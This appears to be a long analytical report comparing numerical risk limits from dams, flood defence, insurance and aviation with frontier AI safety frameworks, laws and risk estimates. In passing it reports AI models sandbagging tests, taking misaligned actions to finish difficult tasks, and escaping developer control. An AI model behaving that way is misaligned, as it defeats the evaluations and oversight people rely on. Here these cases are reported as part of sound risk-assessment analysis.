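| Anthropic | Double | The pace of AI progress, compared with the pace without AI's help |
| Anthropic | Within a factor of 5 | The cost of replacing all its researchers with AI, compared with employing them |
| OpenAI | One-fifth | The time needed for a new generation of models, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | The size of a severe harm |
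| xAI | Fewer than 1 in 20 | The share of restricted weapons questions that a model answers |
| xAI | Fewer than 1 in 2 | The share of cases in which a model lies on a test |

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable.

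For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. The company can choose whether to include estimates of harm in the definitions. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards work less well than expected. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

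The Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words or numbers. A company may rate a risk as "moderate", place it in a grid with labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or give a percentage range and a sum of money. Two companies could therefore comply with estimates that nobody can compare, and neither would have to meet a common limit. European insurance law avoids this problem by setting the same 99.5% confidence level for every company.

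American state laws define the size of a catastrophe. California's Senate Bill 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must contribute to the harm in particular ways, for example by giving expert help with a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law gives no probability at which a risk becomes material. Large developers choose their own thresholds for recognising dangerous abilities and must publish them.

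New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, covered harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. It also banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the definition of covered harm close to California's. These state laws set a number of deaths but no yearly probability, whereas Reclamation's chart for dams plots deaths against the yearly chance of failure.

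### The case for and against numerical limits

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, set out the main arguments in 2024, when most of these frameworks were new or still unwritten. It distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which define directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a given number of percentage points.

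They consider risk thresholds more principled, because a framework exists to limit harm, and an ability matters only if it leads to harm. A common scale would also let a company compare dangers. Without one, it could spend heavily on a small biological risk while neglecting a larger one from cyberattacks. Setting the limit in advance would also make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a promising model, that the risk is acceptable.

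The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to choose favourable assumptions, and when an estimate depends on a chain of uncertain probabilities, those assumptions could easily bring it below the limit. People can also think less carefully when they have a number to meet, as happened when Reclamation's staff came to treat their guideline as a rigid rule.

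Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. In their view, regulators should ultimately set the limits on risk, and risk thresholds could play a more direct part in decisions if risk estimates became more reliable.

An invented example shows how the conversion could work. Suppose a company allows its model to add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a biological catastrophe. The company estimates that 20 groups a year would seriously try to misuse the model and that its safeguards would stop 99% of them, so an average of 0.2 groups a year would get through. To stay within the limit, the model's help must give each of those groups no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of success (0.0001 / 0.2). If the safeguards stopped 99.9% of the groups,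 the permitted chance would rise to 1 in 200.

The company would then have to find out whether its model was that helpful. By the rule of three, showing directly that the chance was below 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 failed attempts. Testers would instead have to measure something easier, such as how many novices can finish one difficult laboratory step, and judge how that relates to the chance of a complete attack.

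The Delta Commission did something similar when it turned a flood probability into a water level that engineers could check, using a relationship that was partly a guess. A company that followed Koessler's advice would likewise need to publish the assumptions behind its thresholds and revise them as evidence came in.

Experience since 2024 has weakened one argument for capability thresholds, that they are easier to assess. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out one of its research thresholds was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It has since revised the definition of its current research threshold twice, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Probabilities of catastrophe are still hard to estimate, but a company using capability thresholds also has to make uncertain judgements, and it does so without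 stating the level of risk it is willing to accept.

### Capability thresholds and design floods

A capability threshold resembles the fixed floods that engineers have long used to design dams. The probable maximum flood, for example, has no stated probability, but an engineer can check whether a spillway is large enough to pass it. Likewise, testers can check whether a model helps novices with laboratory work without first agreeing on how likely a biological attack is.

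Both kinds of standard can hide large differences in risk. Two dams, each designed for its probable maximum flood, can differ a thousandfold in the chance of a larger flood. Two AI models with the same abilities can pose very different risks if one company offers its model only to vetted customers and the other lets anyone download it. Both standards also cover only the dangers that someone chose to include. A larger spillway does not protect a dam from seepage, just as a threshold for weapons does not limit a model's ability to manipulate people. OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 and now deals with it through other policies.

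In function, a capability threshold is more like a dam's hazard class than its design flood. The design flood is a load the dam has to withstand. A capability threshold describes the model and determines how strong its safeguards must be, much as the hazard class determines how large a flood the dam must pass.

The closest equivalent of the design flood is the attacker that safeguards must stop. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends protection against individuals and small teams. Once AI can automate research, it recommends protection against groups backed by the most capable states and against malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Like the probable maximum flood, these attackers have no assigned yearly probability. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of how often such an attacker would try, or how often the safeguards would fail against a weaker one.

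Another difference is that an AI model could behave differently when it is tested, whereas a river gauge may be faulty but does not affect how the river behaves. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use, among the problems it is studying. A model that did this could be above a threshold while its test results put it below.

Hydrologists can also estimate a return period for a water level from records of how often rivers and tides reach different heights. A capability threshold has no such return period because, unlike water that rises above a level and falls again, a dangerous ability usually remains available once a company has released a model that has it. The yearly risk then depends on how many people use the model, what they try to do and how well the safeguards work.

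The risk can also keep growing after a model has crossed the highest threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no level above Critical for cyberattacks, so Astra and any more capable successor fall in the same class. To tell them apart, OpenAI would need either a new threshold or an estimate of the risk.

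## What the same numbers would require of AI

A regulator that wanted to limit the chance of an AI catastrophe directly could copy a number from flood defence, dams or insurance. Koessler and colleagues reviewed standards in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries, and found that most regulators seem to have copied figures from elsewhere, while few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. But the standards for floods, dams and insurance differ so much that the copied limit for a disaster that kills everyone could be 1 in 200 a year, 1 in 8 trillion a year or even less.

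### Six rules and three sizes of disaster

Each cell in the table gives the yearly chance that a rule would allow, followed by the expected deaths per year. The last column assumes a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Rule copied | Event that kills 1,000 | Event that kills 1 million | Event that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| European insurers' solvency rule | 1 in 200; 5 deaths | 1 in 200; 5,000 deaths | 1 in 200; 41 million deaths |
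| Reclamation's limit for dams that would kill up to 10 people | 1 in 10,000; 0.1 | 1 in 10,000; 100 | 1 in 10,000; 820,000 |
| Dutch limit on individual flood risk | 1 in 100,000; 0.01 | 1 in 100,000; 10 | 1 in 100,000; 82,000 |
| Floor of Reclamation's chart | 1 in a million; 0.001 | 1 in a million; 1 | 1 in a million; 8,200 |
| Constant expected life loss of 0.001 a year | 1 in a million; 0.001 | 1 in a billion; 0.001 | 1 in 8.2 trillion; 0.001 |
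| TU Delft's example of a societal-risk limit, 0.11/*N*² | 1 in 9 million; 0.0001 | 1 in 9 trillion; 0.0000001 | 1 in 600 billion billion; almost 0 |

For an event that would kill everyone, even an annual limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow 82,000 expected deaths a year. The insurers' 1-in-200 annual standard would allow a 33% chance of extinction within 80 years.

The rules give different limits because they treat the number of deaths differently. When the death toll rises tenfold, a flat limit stays the same, a limit on expected deaths becomes ten times stricter, and TU Delft's example becomes a hundred times stricter. Reclamation considers the exact slope of its line fairly unimportant. That is reasonable between 10 and 1,000 deaths, where the toll rises by a factor of 100. Between 1,000 and 8.2 billion deaths, it rises by a factor of 8.2 million, so the slope almost entirely determines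 the limit.

Nobody wrote these rules with human extinction in mind. The reasons for the insurers' 1 in 200 standard concern company bankruptcies, and the reasons for Reclamation's floor concern dam budgets, so neither set of reasons can justify accepting the same odds of extinction. Extending the line of constant life loss to extinction treats the death of everyone as 8.2 million times as bad as the death of 1,000 people, which leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

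Regulators disagree widely even about the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance ranges from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. A Dutch nuclear rule sets it at 1 in a billion.

The Dutch limit on individual risk is harder to transfer to AI than the table suggests, because it directly limits the probability of an event only if the event would kill everyone exposed to it. If an attack could strike anywhere and killed a million people at random, each person in the world would have about a 1 in 8,200 chance of dying in it. The limit would then allow one such attack every 12 years, or 82 attacks a year that each killed 1,000 people. For a danger spread across the whole world, a limit on individual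 risk does little unless the regulator also limits societal risk.

The limit's unit matters too. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have at most a 1 in a billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. An AI system that ran all year at that limit would have a 1 in 114,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, close to the Dutch figure. If a developer ran 1,000 copies, each of which could independently cause the catastrophe, the yearly chance would be about 0.9%.

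### Van Dantzig's optimum with AI inputs

Instead of copying a number, a regulator could copy van Dantzig's method and look for the point where extra safety costs as much as it saves. Let *C* be the one-off cost of cutting the yearly chance of a catastrophe tenfold, *D* the damage it would do, and *r* the discount rate. The optimal yearly chance is:

*p*\* = *C* × *r* / (2.3 × *D*)

This is the dike formula with *C*/2.3 in place of *k* × *B*, because raising a dike by 2.3 × *B* metres makes a flood ten times less likely. The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10.

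Suppose the regulator values a life at $10 million, ignores other damage and uses a discount rate of 3%. In the cheaper of two hypothetical cases, spending $100 billion on safety would cut the chance of a catastrophe tenfold.

In the other case, delaying an AI system to make it safer also delays any benefits it would bring, whereas the land behind a dike is there whether or not engineers raise the dike. If AI's benefits were worth $2 trillion a year, and waiting a year were the only way to cut the chance tenfold, *C* would be $2 trillion.

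| Event | Damage | Optimal yearly chance if *C* is $100 billion | Optimal yearly chance if *C* is $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 1,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 8 | no limit |
| Kills 1 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 380 |
| Kills everyone | $82,000 trillion | 1 in 63 million | 1 in 3.1 million |

For an event that kills 1,000 people, the formula hardly limits the risk, because even the cheaper safety work costs ten times as much as the damage from one event. Large benefits raise the optimal level of risk in every row.

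A simpler test, whether the benefits exceed the expected harm, is more lenient still. If AI produced benefits of $2 trillion a year, it would pass with a 1 in 5 annual chance of killing a million people, or a 1 in 41,000 annual chance of killing everyone. Van Dantzig's method also requires any further safety measure that is worth its cost, so a developer couldn't use large benefits to excuse a danger that was cheap to remove.

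Shipping regulators used company revenue to measure aviation's benefits, calculated the revenue for each death aviation causes, and applied the same ratio to ships, according to Koessler and colleagues. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, according to *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). If airlines earn roughly $1 trillion a year, an AI industry with the same revenue would be allowed to cause 150 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a 1 in 55 million chance each year of killing everyone. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. The ratio would also let an industry with ten times the revenue impose ten times the risk on the same people.

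The formula fails for extinction because nobody has agreed on a price for it. Figures such as $10 million per life come from how people value small risks. Multiplying $10 million by 8.2 billion people gives about 700 times the world's yearly output, which nobody could pay or receive. If the regulator counted a hundred times as many lives, to include future generations, the optimum would fall from 1 in 63 million to 1 in 6.3 billion. If it treated extinction as an infinite loss, the optimum would be zero, and the regulator would have to forbid any AI system with any chance of causing extinction. Van Dantzig faced a smaller version of this problem with flood deaths and left the authorities to decide how to value them.

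The discount rate, *r*, could also be a problem. Van Dantzig calculated it by subtracting the growth rate of wealth from the interest rate, so if AI made wealth grow as fast as the interest rate, *r* and the optimal probability of disaster would both be zero.

An exact price would matter less if adding safety were as easy as raising a dike. In the cheaper case, moving from the optimum for a million deaths to the optimum for extinction takes almost four tenfold reductions in risk, which would cost about $390 billion. A regulator unsure of the price could require the extra safety anyway. But the figure of $100 billion per tenfold reduction is invented, and AI developers have no equivalent of the tide records that van Dantzig used to estimate how much safety each metre of dike would add. The cost could also rise with each tenfold reduction, as it does for dams.

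### Sharing one limit among developers

However a regulator sets an industry-wide limit, it has to divide that limit among developers before any of them can apply it. If the limit on the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and six developers each release four models a year, equal shares give each developer 1 in 600,000 and each model 1 in 2.4 million. A developer that applied the full 1 in 100,000 to each of its models would allow each one 24 times its share of the risk.

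The regulator could divide each developer's share again by cause, as Dutch engineers do for dikes. If loss of control over AI were allotted 30%, each developer could have at most a 1 in 2 million chance per year of causing a catastrophe that way, or 1 in 8 million per release.

The rules for American rocket launches moved in the opposite direction, from separate limits to a combined one. According to Koessler and colleagues, the rules used to set a limit of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the old total of 90 in a million. Operators can now trade one danger against another. A launch with a debris risk of 60 in a million and almost no risk from the other two would have broken the old rule but meets the new one. A combined limit for AI would give developers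 the same freedom, provided they could estimate all the dangers on one scale.

The launch limit applies to each launch, so a hundred launches at the limit would add up to a 1% risk. A limit per AI release would also leave the total risk uncapped unless the regulator limited the number of releases. Models also stay in use, whereas a launch is soon over. If every model from the past three years were still available, there would be 72 of them, and each would have to stay below 1 in 7.2 million a year to keep the total below 1 in 100,000.

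Dividing by the number of models assumes that they would fail separately. If they all had the same weakness, and the same attackers would exploit it, the total risk would be closer to the risk from one model than to the sum of their risks, as when high water threatens every stretch of a dike at once.

Similar models also create a loophole if developers count only the risk they add. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many organisations increasingly rely on this "marginal risk", but measure it against different baselines. Suppose attackers have a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe with the help of any one of six similar models. Each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, because the other five models would still be available if it withdrew its own, even though the six together had used up the entire cap. Koessler and colleagues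 warn that if companies take into account the risk from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The regulator would also need to reserve some of the cap for new companies and for models that anyone can download and modify. Reserving half would reduce each release's share to 1 in 4.8 million.

### Limits that people have proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million. He describes this as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors (quoted in Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

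In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he argued that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Since extinction would kill everyone, that equals 8 to 82 expected deaths a year. He concluded that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

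Russell's nuclear figure is stricter than many real limits. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) gives the limit for reactor core damage as 1 in 10,000 a year in the United States and 1 in 100,000 in France. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a blog post that collects limits from many fields, lists 1 in 10 million for France and Russia, but only for a large release of radioactive material. If Russell had started from the American core damage limit and made it 10 to 100 times stricter, he would have got 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

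His basic argument, that extinction should be less likely than a meltdown, doesn't depend on the exact nuclear figure, but it also doesn't determine how much less likely extinction should be. Even a factor of 100 is small compared with the difference in deaths.

The blog post argues that we should tolerate considerably less risk from AI than from the collapse of a skyscraper, because everyone's lives are at stake and there would be no second chance. The European building rules it lists aim for a yearly failure chance of about 1 in 10 million for grandstands and concert halls. The post sets no number for AI and argues that regulators shouldn't ask for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

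Others have asked companies to estimate the risk without saying how much would be acceptable. The physicist Max Tegmark wants them to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. He calls this probability the "Compton constant" after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have accepted the first atomic bomb test after the odds of setting the atmosphere alight were calculated at slightly less than 1 in 3 million. Tegmark thinks that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules. Compton's figure is an imperfect precedent for a limit because it applied to one test, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

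SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, wants each company to state the probability and severity of harm it will accept and to derive its capability thresholds from them. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its account of this approach, argues that companies already choose a risk limit, without stating it, whenever they set a capability threshold. It describes a typical conversation in which one person worries that a model could cause more than a million deaths, and the other puts the chance at about 5% and considers that acceptable because the risk of inaction is at least as high.

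A 5% chance of a million deaths means 50,000 expected deaths. Stating that figure would show that the two people disagree about what is acceptable as well as about what the model can do, though it wouldn't settle the argument. It would also let others challenge the claim about inaction. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* rejects that claim in the case of extinction, because humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could prevent.

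*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly recommends stating a maximum for each type of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity such as deaths or economic damage. It scores one company 7% on setting a risk tolerance because the company's framework only implied one through its capability thresholds.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at Berkeley go less far, explicitly declining to draw red lines. They think estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They advise companies and governments to leave a margin of safety, compare a model's effects with an appropriate baseline and accept thresholds that are "good, not perfect". The paper also covers harms such as discrimination and the erosion of social norms, which a limit on deaths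 would miss.

Experts lean towards several limits instead of one. In late 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists to rate their agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
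| Between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels, companies should reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Other industries' thresholds may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
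| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The support for different limits matches Russell's statement to NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. The experts mildly favoured drawing on other industries but doubted that those industries' numbers would fit. These views are consistent if the experts meant to use the numbers only as a starting point. The survey didn't include a question about what the number should be, and Schuett and colleagues warn that its questions may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

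### What the public would accept

Noetel reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He puts a passenger's risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. As a yearly limit on the probability of extinction, that figure would fall between the floor of Reclamation's chart and Russell's proposal, and would mean about 270 expected deaths a year. But the respondents didn't choose the figure, and some may not know how safe flying is.

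The respondents' other answers suggest looser limits. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, so up to half might accept it. Spread over 75 years, a 1% risk is about 1 in 7,500 a year, 4,000 times the aviation figure. People may demand more safety when asked about it in general than when a question describes the benefits of taking the risk.

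About 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Van Dantzig's formula requires this kind of information about what people would give up for a tenfold reduction in risk. The answers show that most respondents value those ten years of AI less than a 4.5-percentage-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe. But the question was hypothetical, and they might feel differently if the delay held up a treatment they needed.

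### The odds that AI leaders and forecasters give

Several people who build or study AI have stated odds of catastrophe far above any of these proposed limits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives most of the figures below. Sundar Pichai's figure comes from Whitworth, and the forecasters' range comes from Noetel. The last column shows the odds spread evenly over the stated period.

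| Source of the estimate | Event | Odds | Period | Equivalent yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Human extinction | Over 10% | Ten years | Over 1 in 95 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | Human extinction | 10–20% | Not stated | Unknown |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Catastrophe | Up to 20% | Not stated | Unknown |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Not stated | Unknown |
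| Sundar Pichai, head of Google | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 10% | Not stated | Unknown |
| Forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments | Catastrophe | 2–12% | By 2100 | 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 590 |

The missing time periods make a large difference. A 20% chance is about 1 in 90 a year if spread over 20 years, and 1 in 450 if spread over a century. The estimates also refer to different events, since things could go very badly without everyone dying. The five people named are also not a representative sample of experts, because high odds attract more attention than low ones. Axios adds that inside an AI company, a figure such as 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

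Even so, Hubinger's estimate would exceed the insurers' limit of 1 in 200, the most lenient in the first table. The forecasters' range would meet that limit, but it is about 3 to 17 times Reclamation's 1 in 10,000 and at least 27,000 times the 1 in 100 million that Russell wants.

Noetel makes a similar comparison using expected deaths. He calculates that the forecasters' estimates make AI at least 4,000 times as dangerous as commercial aviation, which would be about 600,000 expected deaths a year. A 1 in 14,000 yearly chance of killing everyone would have the same expected toll. Noetel says Australians "currently face" this risk, but the forecasts run to 2100, and most of the danger could come from systems nobody has built yet. All of these odds are for AI development as a whole, so a regulator couldn't use them to decide whether one company's next model would exceed its 1 in 2.4 million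 share.

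## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough

A developer that had to keep each model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe below 1 in 2.4 million could rely on a rough estimate if it knew how large the error could be. For example, if the true chance were known to be less than ten times the estimate, an estimate of 1 in 24 million would show that the model met the limit. Flood engineers can check their methods against river records, and insurers against claims, but people who model AI risk have mostly had to compare one expert's judgement with another's.

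### From test scores to yearly losses

SaferAI's study of cybercrime is a detailed example of how such an estimate works. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. They range from phishing by an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend to espionage by a leading cyber power. Each model multiplies four factors:

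expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the probabilities along a chain of steps, as in the event tree for a dam. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and include getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving to other computers.

The team first estimated the factors for attackers who get no useful help from AI, relying mostly on figures from before criminals used AI widely. To measure how capable an AI system is, the team reviewed more than 20 tests of hacking ability and chose two: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Experts then estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Their answers link test scores to the factors,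 so the team can estimate the risk from a new model from its scores.

An invented example shows how the factors combine.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of completing each of five steps | 55% | 60% |
| Chance of completing all five | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $550,000 |
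| **Expected yearly damage** | **$50 million** | **$154 million** |

The expected damage triples even though none of the inputs rises by more than half. Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four factors is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result is typically wrong by a factor of four (2^√4). If an expert is too optimistic by a factor of two about all four, the result is too low by a factor of 16.

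Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, so that the result reflects this uncertainty. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to build a distribution of results. Using one expert at a time keeps an optimist's low estimates together.

### How far the experts disagreed

Human experts provided estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and then revise them after a group discussion. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight models, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and a human specialist checked for implausible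 answers.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for amateur phishing. The expected damage fell in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The original estimates allowed for a small chance of very high values, which raised their averages. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges, so the average could fall even if AI made little difference.

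The team compared simulated and human experts on the ransomware model. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

The human experts also disagreed with one another. Some estimates were so high that the average was above the 75th percentile. Experts whose views were far from the group's should have given wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the group's view and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of their estimate without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value.

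Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the comparisons between scenarios more useful. Even for a common crime with thousands of victims, these estimates are less certain than Kind's dike standards, which had a fivefold range.

### What the models leave out

Even an accurate estimate of this kind could not be compared directly with a return-period limit, because it gives the average damage per year. An average of $154 million could come from 280 ordinary attacks every year or from one $15.4 billion disaster per century. The distribution of results doesn't separate these cases either, because it shows how unsure the experts are about the average, not how much damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest modelling extreme losses separately.

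The list of scenarios is also incomplete. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that 22 experts at a workshop warned that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can show that a developer exceeds a limit, but not that it meets one.

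Other simplifications make the estimates too high. SaferAI's models assume that attackers can use all of the AI system's capabilities, as if it had no safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their methods. Nobody knows whether these errors outweigh the missing scenarios.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when the steps depend on a common cause. Suppose experts think a new model is equally likely to be good or bad at hacking. A good one would complete each of four steps 90% of the time, and a bad one 10% of the time. Each step then has a 50% chance of success overall, and multiplying the four gives 6%. The correct answer is 33%, because a model that is good at one step is good at all of them. Murray and colleagues reduce this error by asking about a specific level of ability, but two models with the same test score can still differ.

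Modelling every such connection would require many more estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that five factors have 10 possible pairwise correlations, and ten have 45. They report doubts that more detailed models are worthwhile when the data are so poor.

They add that researchers can test only parts of a risk model, because no AI catastrophe has occurred. For instance, researchers could give novice hackers an AI system and see how many complete one step of an attack. If experts had predicted that 60% would succeed and only 45 of 100 did, the prediction would probably be too high, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 55%. The test would improve the estimate for that step but wouldn't show whether the risk model included the right steps.

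### Asking for the total directly

Specialists could study a new AI system and directly estimate the damage it would cause each year, instead of estimating dozens of factors. They might do at least as well, because they could allow for effects that models with a fixed chain of steps leave out. For example, if an attack became very profitable, more criminals would try it, companies would spend more on defence and governments might step in.

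SaferAI's researchers reply that specialists find narrow questions easier to answer. Two people asked a broad question may imagine different attackers and victims, and so give different numbers even though they agree on the facts. Some older studies of expert judgement also found that breaking a question into parts improved the answers. Modelling the steps separately also helps defenders see where the risk comes from and decide what to fix.

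These are good reasons to build the models, but they don't show that the totals are accurate, and a regulator enforcing a limit needs the total. If experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers have settled that question for them. The obvious test is to use both methods on the same scenario. If the answers differed tenfold, a regulator would know that at least one was badly wrong. SaferAI hopes to run this test but has lacked the time and money.

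### Estimates in broad bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method with less precise numbers and wider coverage, based on the risk assessments used for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors go through an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, and ask what harm each could cause at its highest plausible level. They trace the steps from the system to the harm, and work backwards from possible harms to their causes. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, each covering perhaps a factor of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions.

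Broad probability bands can sometimes show whether a risk is below a limit. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10% if the previous steps have happened. The chance of all three is then between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000, so assessors can't tell whether it is below a limit of 1 in 10,000. If new evidence showed that one step had a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, the range would become 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000, which is entirely below the limit. This conclusion could still be wrong if the bands were wrong or assessors had missed other pathways to the catastrophe.

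### Anthropic's risk reports

Developers' own risk assessments are even vaguer. Anthropic concluded in a 2025 pilot report that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". It also rated risks in words in its 2026 reports.

In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Webull reported that Anthropic had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as "low", but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further progress. SaferAI's method would have the same problem once a model could solve every task in the method's two tests.

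Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its protection against biological weapons. In May 2025 it introduced programs that block dangerous requests, but they missed 133 million conversations with contractors before April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The discovery led Anthropic to raise its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though none of its ratings is above "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

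A small gap can matter a lot when the safeguards are otherwise strong. If filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, letting 1% of those requests go through an unfiltered channel almost doubles the number that get through. Contractors are probably much less likely than the public to be planning an attack, so the actual effect may have been small. But Anthropic's earlier assessment could not have accounted for the gap, because the company did not know about it.

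When a risk is rated in words, outsiders can't tell how much it has changed. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this by assigning its terms probability ranges, so that "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. Anthropic could do the same, even if each term covered a wide range. For now, Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold.

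In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi welcomes that the August report covers both the absolute risk and the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause, but he finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main dangers in the report. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but did not.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments with access to unpublished material. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and cast doubt on its survey evidence. This criticism of the argument does not imply that the risk was high.

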